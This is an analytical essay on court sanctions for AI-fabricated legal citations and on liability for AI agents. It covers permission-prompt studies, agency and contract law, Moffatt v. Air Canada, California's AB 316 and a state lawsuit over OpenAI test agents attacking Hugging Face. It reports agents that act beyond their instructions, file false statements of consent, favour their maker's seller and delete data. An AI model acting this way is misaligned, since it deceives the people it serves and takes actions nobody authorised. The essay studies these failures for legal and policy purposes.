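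Some lawyers have filed false citations again after a sanction or a warning. Raja Rajan, a New Jersey lawyer, paid a $2,500 fine for fake citations and then filed more of them. Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a second fine of only $950 because he had already paid more than $73,500 in sanctions. Judge Kai Scott fined him $5,000, twice the first amount, and said a third offence would lead to a referral to the disciplinary board. Feldman, the lawyer in *Flycatcher*, filed another citation to an invented case three weeks after a judge had warned him.

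Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case among her 114. Four had two cases each and one had four, for a total of 12. All five worked alone or in small firms. The lawyer with four cases was called out in all of them within 30 days, and may well have filed some or all of those papers before any court had punished him. If so, his repeated mistakes don't show that a sanction failed to deter him.

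Five of roughly 110 lawyers, about one in 20, were repeaters. The rate may be low partly because many of the cases were only a few months old when Pfefferkorn downloaded them, so the lawyers had had little time to offend again. Some may also have left practice, and suspended lawyers can't file anything, which prevents false citations without showing that the lawyers learned anything. But judges and opponents also check citations more closely when a lawyer has been caught before, which would raise the rate.

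It would be more useful to know whether harsher sanctions lead to fewer repeat offenses. Suppose 5% of lawyers who receive a mild sanction offend again, and a severe sanction cuts this to 2.5%. A researcher would need about 900 lawyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Vaquill AI counts 587 American entries involving lawyers in total. The repeat offenders show that a fine and a warning sometimes fail, but there aren't yet enough cases to find out how often, or what would work better.

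### Whether the record works as a natural experiment

Courts have responded to similar errors with different penalties and rules, and comparing them could help show which response works. The comparison needs an error rate for all filings, including those in which nobody noticed an error, measured the same way in every court. The courts must be similar in other respects, and none should have adopted its rule because errors were rising there. The people filing must also know about the rule and at least sometimes follow it.

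The existing record meets almost none of these conditions. Judges sanction worse conduct more heavily, and some courts, such as the Eastern District of Texas, wrote or revised their rules in response to a run of bad filings. A court that adopts a rule may also start looking harder for false citations, so its reported cases go up even as errors go down.

People may also not follow the rules. Paul Crampton, chief justice of Canada's Federal Court, said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 contained the declaration of AI-generated content that the court requires, as reported in National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. If AI had written 3.5% of those filings, the share that Shah and Levy's detector flagged in American complaints that year, about 980 should have had a declaration. Crampton thought that people were either not using AI, unaware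 of the rule or deliberately ignoring it. Not using AI seems unlikely to explain much of the gap. This is probably the best evidence on any AI rule, and it suggests that a disclosure rule that the court barely enforces has almost no effect on disclosure. It doesn't show whether the court's notice made anyone check their citations.

Sanctions are harder to study than rules because lawyers hear about sanctions imposed by other courts. *Mata* was in the news everywhere, so there is no comparable group of lawyers who practised in 2024 and were not exposed to that coverage. Comparing courts can show whether a local rule further reduces false citations, but not how many there would have been if no court had punished anyone.

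Most research on the cases has not examined whether sanctions reduce false citations. Legalytics' *After the Hallucination*, for example, examines 100 recently resolved cases from Charlotin's database to see how lawyers' responses affected their penalties, which is useful to a lawyer who has just been caught.

### Designs that could answer the question

Many American federal courts assign new cases to judges more or less at random. If only some of a court's judges have an AI order, lawyers there become subject to one largely by chance. A researcher could compare the rate of false citations between the two groups of judges, using all the briefs filed in that court over the same months. Law360's tracker of federal AI orders already lists the court, judge and date, which is most of the information needed to sort the cases.

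Complaints provide a check on this design. Lawyers file them before learning who the judge will be, an uncertainty the National Law Review article objects to. The order therefore shouldn't affect complaints, and if they already differ between the two groups, something is wrong with the comparison. The design has two drawbacks. A judge who writes an AI order may be stricter in other ways, so the result would reflect the kind of judge as well as the order. Lawyers who practise before both groups may also get into the habit of checking everything, which would be good for the courts but would hide the order's effect.

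When courts adopt a rule in different years, researchers can compare those that have it with those that don't yet. Canada looks promising for this comparison. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, found that 167 had no AI policy and 19 required disclosure. The rules of Manitoba's and Yukon's superior courts took effect in June 2023, the Federal Court's in December 2023, and those of two Quebec tribunals in late 2025. Yukon added a duty to certify in 2026.

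However, the reported cases are too few for this comparison. Macintosh Zheng counts 186 decisions by early July 2026, fewer than one per court or tribunal, and only 45 bodies had reported any by mid-April. Most of the bodies compared would have no reported cases. Researchers would have to examine the filings directly.

They would also have to account for local events unrelated to the rules. In the federal court in Vermont, cases brought by people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all of the increase came from people asking the court to make the immigration service decide their applications, and online guides had recommended using Copilot and suing in Vermont, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. Raw counts would have made a rule adopted there that year seem to fail badly.

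Florida offers a cleaner comparison. The duty to vouch for citations took effect statewide in June 2026, but only some local courts had their own AI orders, which they gave up. If false citations then rose in those courts relative to the others, the local orders had probably helped. Otherwise, they were probably redundant, at least once the statewide duty existed.

Researchers studying a single court with no comparison group can still look for a break in the trend. Cohen-Sasson did this for self-representation. The share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers rose by 0.08 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 3 points a year afterwards. He doesn't attribute even this large change to AI, because his models can't rule out every other cause. A local court rule would have a much smaller effect, which would be harder to distinguish from the effects of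 other causes.

**Audits of all filings.** Each of these designs needs someone to check the citations in ordinary filings as well as in those that caused trouble. In *What A Court Doc Audit Reveals About Erroneous Filings*, Ash (2026) asks what errors a careful audit of a thousand recent court documents would find. Testing a rule would require auditing filings from before and after it began, or with and without it, and a thousand documents might not be enough. If 2% of filings contained a false citation and a rule halved that share, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 2,300 filings in each group, and more if the same lawyers appeared repeatedly. At 20 citations per filing, two groups of 2,300 would contain about 92,000 citations to check.

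Software would have to do most of that, and its mistakes could easily outnumber the fabrications it found. Liu and colleagues' GPT-5 agent raised about 0.4 false alarms per sound citation, and at that rate people would have to clear up some 37,000 of them. A plain database look-up is cheaper but only as reliable as the database. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes an automated test in which 13% to 21% of an AI system's citations to statutes seemed to be hallucinated. But all 54 distinct citations flagged for one system were real and missing from the test's index. With a more complete index, the method identified fabricated provisions quite precisely.

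Gaps of this kind do less harm if they affect both groups equally, because they then add roughly the same number of false alarms to each. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a study of four large collections of academic papers, uses this by comparing how often references can't be matched to any real publication with the level before language models became common. Typing errors and missing records have always left some references unmatched, so the relevant measure is the increase. Unmatched references rose sharply, especially from 2024, and were more common in papers with stronger signs of AI writing. Court filings from before ChatGPT could provide a similar baseline if the database covers old and new decisions equally well.

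Nobody seems to have published a study that uses any of these designs to test whether a sanction or an AI rule reduced false citations. The next good opportunity is the Tenth Circuit's certification rule, which takes effect at the start of 2027. Briefs filed there and in the other federal appeals courts during 2026 are already on record, so researchers could count the false citations in them before the rule takes effect.

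## What carries over to AI agents

Whether or not sanctions deter false citations, courts have had little trouble deciding whom to sanction, because they start with whoever signed the brief. The same rule may not suit AI agents, which take a series of actions with little or no human review of each one. An agent might email customers, buy supplies, change a company's software or file documents with a court.

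### Why the signature works for briefs

Five conditions make it fairly easy to hold the signer responsible for a brief:

- A named person adopts the output, because a brief has no effect until somebody files it under their name.
- Checking whether a case exists is cheap and has a definite answer.
- An opponent has a reason to check, since exposing a false citation helps them win.
- The error can come to light before it does lasting harm, because the other side usually replies before the judge rules.
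- The court has power over the filer.

These conditions sometimes fail even for briefs. In *Noland*, the opponents apparently noticed nothing, and in *Payne*, the false citations reached a signed order. The table shows how the conditions apply to four things an agent might do by itself.

| Condition | Sends messages | Buys things | Changes code | Files documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person adopts the output | Only if someone reads the message first | Rarely, if the agent can pay by itself | Often for the finished code, less often for commands run along the way | No, although a lawyer's name appears on it |
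| Cheap, definite check | For facts, but not for tone or promises | For the price, but not for whether it was the best offer | Partly, by running tests | For citations, less so for facts about the case |
| Someone else has reason to check | The recipient, if the message harms them | Not a seller who gained from the mistake | Often nobody, until something breaks | The opponent |
| Caught before lasting harm | Seldom, once the message has gone | Often, if the seller accepts returns | Not if the agent deleted the only copy | Usually, unless the judge acts at once |
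| A forum has power over the user | Only after a lawsuit or complaint | Only after a lawsuit or complaint | The employer, or a court after a lawsuit | The court, immediately |

A user can easily check an agent's purchase and still miss a problem. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. The receipt is accurate and the price is within the limit, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

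Code changes fit the conditions worst. An agent may run hundreds of commands to produce one program, and a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code that a person later reviews.

### How closely people supervise agents

Many agents ask permission before a risky step. The evidence suggests that the user's click often isn't equivalent to a signature, though it looks a bit like one.

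Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have reduced misses from 116 to 110.

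Anthropic sells this agent and published the figures to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, the figure was 61%. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long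 people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many actions they approve. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

Permission prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

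Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. Restrepo and colleagues argue that a long run of correct output also makes lawyers less careful just before a fabrication, which makes spot checks inadequate. Their evidence that output switches suddenly from correct to fabricated is a highly simplified mathematical model, but Anthropic's testers did become less careful as they saw more prompts.

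### An AI agent is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, called the principal, and under that person's control. Riedl and Desai point out that software can't agree to anything and can't suffer a penalty. If you tell a human agent to spend up to $100 on sending a parcel, and the agent exceeds their authority by spending $150, the agent owes you $50. An AI agent that did the same would owe you nothing, so you, the courier or the AI agent's maker would bear the loss.

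Courts can hold someone responsible for what an AI agent does without calling the software a legal agent. American agency law generally treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that judges will look at the conduct of the deployer, the person or organisation that put the system to work. If the deployer configured the agent, gave it login details and presented it to the public as acting on its behalf, a court will probably hold the deployer responsible for what the agent did. A human agent would owe duties of loyalty and care. Software can't owe them, so the paper argues that the law must place them elsewhere, for instance on the deployer.

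A vendor can still be liable under agency law, because a company can be a legal agent even though its software can't. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, which involved a claim that a company selling AI screening of job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the claim proceed but did not decide whether it was true. The theory would be harder to apply to a citation case, because the vendor in *Mobley* had allegedly taken over part of the employers' hiring, whereas Thomson Reuters only supplied Howe with a drafting tool.

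Contract law dealt with automation long before chatbots. Most American states have adopted a 1999 uniform act on electronic transactions. The text in the Maine Legislature's records defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of acting "without review or action by an individual". Ohio's version, reproduced by the legal research site Trellis, allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. According to the technology company TinyFish, a federal law from 2000 also requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person it would bind.

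Under these statutes, a business that sets up an automated ordering system can be bound by the system's orders without approving each one. James Toomey, a legal scholar cited in Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), objects that AI models can't intend to make a contract, any more than a cloud that happens to spell out a sentence intends to communicate. That may be right, but the statutes don't require the program to have intentions.

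UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations' commission on trade law, goes further, though it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. For example, a seller who receives an order for 10,000 boxes of paper from a two-person law office might have to ask before shipping it. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. That buyer would have a weaker case for rejecting the purchase, because some people do pay high delivery charges.

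Negligence covers harm outside contracts. The injured person must show that the deployer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that deployers ought to foresee such harm now that there are published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions. On this view, a responsible director could not approve an agent unless its authority was limited and revocable.

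### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

An early ruling against a deployer applied negligence law to an airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

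In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that it in effect treated the chatbot as a "separate legal entity", a phrase people often misattribute to the airline. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

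Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Lawyers, by contrast, must check everything. These positions are consistent if responsibility falls on whoever presents the output to somebody else. Air Canada presented the answer to Moffatt, much as a lawyer presents a brief to a judge.

*Moffatt* is a weak precedent for AI agents, however. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose decisions don't bind courts. The chatbot only gave information and didn't book or refund anything. The airline also provided no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers didn't have to decide what would happen to a company that had tested its system carefully and still got a wrong answer.

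### California bars one excuse

California has since ruled out the argument that Rivers rejected. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI alleged to have caused harm may not argue as a defence that the AI did so autonomously. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that it knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that argument, and cited *Moffatt* as an example of a failed attempt.

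The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame another person or entity under the final text, published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

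A company can't argue that its agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Judges will have to draw a fine distinction between the two arguments. An agent's independence is often the reason its actions are hard to foresee, so the company will still present much of the same evidence, but it will also have to explain what it knew and what precautions it took.

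Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law "a simple but powerful guardrail". The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, called it "a small step" and noted that it didn't make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove. "A small step" seems the better description. The law also has little bearing on court sanctions, which don't depend on anyone suing for damages.

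### One lawyer and two filings

Suppose a lawyer in an American federal court uses an agent in two ways. The agent drafts a brief for the lawyer to approve, and separately files a request for more time while the lawyer is asleep.

| Step | The brief | The request for more time |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The lawyer asks for a brief opposing dismissal | Months earlier, the lawyer told the agent to handle routine filings |
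| Drafting | The agent cites 20 cases, one of them invented | The agent asks for 14 more days and adds that the opponent agrees, which is false |
| Review | The lawyer has time to open the cases | Nobody reads the request |
| Signature | The lawyer decides to file the brief | The agent adds the lawyer's name and files the request |
| Discovery | The opponent can't find one of the cases and tells the court | The judge grants the request next morning, and the opponent then complains |
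| Explanation | The lawyer can describe what was and wasn't checked | The lawyer learns about the request from the complaint |

The signature rule fits the brief well, because the lawyer had time to read all 20 cases and chose to file without doing so. It doesn't matter that an agent wrote the brief instead of a chatbot or a junior colleague.

The rule assumes that a signature shows somebody considered the document and adopted it. That assumption fails when an AI agent signs a request through a lawyer's account and the lawyer never reviews it. The signature then shows only that the lawyer once gave the agent access to the account.

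A court could still find a lawyer responsible for a filing that an AI agent made on the lawyer's general instruction. Under the federal civil rules, a filing made through a person's account counts as signed if that person authorised it and their name is on it. If the general instruction was enough authorisation, the lawyer has vouched for the filing without any inquiry, as two of the lawyers did in *Wadsworth*. If it wasn't enough, the filing is unsigned, and the court must strike it unless the lawyer promptly corrects the omission.

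Fault is harder to establish. Suppose the agent had filed 300 such requests without a mistake. The lawyer was arguably careless to let it continue unsupervised, but did not know that the next request would very probably be false. In New York's federal courts, a judge considering sanctions without a motion from the other side would struggle to find the bad faith required. The lawyer's real mistake was setting up a system in which nobody would read the filings, and the signature on this one request is little evidence of that decision.

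### What could replace the signature

**Approval points** would keep a person involved, but only at the few steps that matter. The lawyer could let the agent prepare any document but require a person to click to approve each filing. Anthropic's figures give some support for fewer, larger decisions, since users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they have spotted a danger, but they are at least reading the plans. The prompt should also show the effect of the action, because "Tell the court that the opponent agrees" would alert the lawyer better than "file document 14".

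Logs wouldn't have stopped the false request, but they would show that the agent never contacted the opponent. A complete log could also have saved the judges in *Fletcher* much of their search for the source of the false quotations. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues recorded or audited what their agents did. A log is useful only if the court can get it, and the user or vendor may not want to hand it over.

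**Limits on authority** can prevent some mistakes. The lawyer could block the agent from filing anything that mentions the opponent's consent unless the filing includes an email from the opponent. A purchasing agent could have a spending cap, and a coding agent could work on a copy of the data. But whoever sets a limit has to anticipate the mistake. Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions and still did more than the user had asked.

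**Strict liability** would make the deployer pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes such a proposal by the legal scholar Lior, who draws on the rule that employers are liable for what their employees do at work. Lior also allows for several parties, such as the developer and the deployer, to be responsible at once.

A rough calculation shows what this would add to negligence. It assumes that an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, one of which causes a $5,000 loss. Human review costs $1 per action, an automated check costs five cents, and each catches errors as often as it did in Anthropic's experiment.

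| Precaution | Monthly cost | Expected loss it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of every action | $10,000 | $680 |
| Automated check | $500 | $4,450 |

Courts deciding negligence commonly weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. On these numbers, a deployer would be careless to skip the automated check but not to skip human review, which costs far more than it saves. With the check in place, the expected loss is still $550 a month. Under negligence law, the victims would bear that loss because the deployer took reasonable care. Strict liability would shift it to the deployer. The catch rates come from one experiment with dangerous computer commands and could be very different for emails or court filings.

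The usual objection to strict liability is that it would discourage people from using agents. *The Agent Economy* (2026) warns that sponsors who bear full liability will keep tight control over their agents, which will limit what the agents can do. Tight control seems like an advantage when an agent has access to a court's filing system. A more serious problem would be deployers giving up useful agents because they couldn't afford one very large claim.

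**Compulsory insurance** is meant to deal with that problem. *The Agent Economy* describes a version in which every agent must carry liability insurance. The insurer pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. In the example above, the premium would have to be somewhat more than $550 a month. Victims would no longer depend on a deployer's ability to pay, and insurers could charge less for agents with good limits and logs.

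Insurers would first need reliable data on how often agents cause harm, and such data hardly exists. Stanford Law School considers liability for each individual output "practically uninsurable" and prefers to ask whether the designer built adequate controls. That may be too pessimistic for a narrow agent that files one type of form, but the concern is fair for a general assistant. Insurance also pays only money, which is little use to a client who loses a custody case.

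### Whether the user should answer for everything

The best argument for keeping the duty on the user is that it already works without any new law, as Restrepo and colleagues say of court filings. A judge doesn't have to understand the model or work out which company's component failed. The same duty applied to the use of ChatGPT in 2023 and applies to the use of agents now, whereas a statute about a particular technology can be out of date within a year. The user also chose to delegate the work and benefits from the time saved.

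However, a duty to verify makes people answerable for things they could not realistically have reviewed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from agents. If 86% of testers miss a dangerous command, it is hard to claim a reasonable person would have caught it. Punishing users may not make them more careful either, since developers who knew about the dangers approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The vendor, not the user, also decides how many approval prompts to show and how clear they are.

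A user can't review 10,000 agent actions, which is a good argument against requiring people to verify every action but a weaker one against holding them responsible at all. The user can still decide, once and at a human pace, whether the agent should be able to delete files, spend money or write to a judge. A workable duty would be to avoid giving an agent powers whose misuse the user could neither undo nor pay for, and to keep a record of what it does.

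The objection about speed hardly applies to court filings. A lawyer can read a request for more time in a few minutes, and no client needs a lawyer to file hundreds of unread documents overnight. Courts can reasonably keep requiring a person to read everything before it is filed, and treat an unattended filing as a violation in itself. The cases are harder when agents are valuable because nobody has to watch each step.

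### California goes after the developer

California is trying to hold an AI developer directly responsible, which the courts in the citation cases did not do. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets public authorities act against threats to the community. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports an accusation of deceptive safety claims. The state can sue under these theories without being a customer who lost money, so it avoids some of the obstacles that a sanctioned lawyer would face in a product liability suit.

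The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This anticipates the argument that AB 316 leaves open. It also resembles the negligence case against the lawyer with the filing agent, because the alleged fault is in how OpenAI set up and monitored the tests, not in anyone's approval of a particular action.

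*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If that is true, a rule requiring developers to keep logs would achieve little without a duty to hand them over.

The suit is closer to the citation cases than it first appears, because OpenAI was both the developer and the user of the agents. There was no separate user, such as a lawyer or customer, to blame. If a customer had been running the agents, AB 316 would have allowed OpenAI to argue that the customer chose the task, granted the access and failed to supervise.
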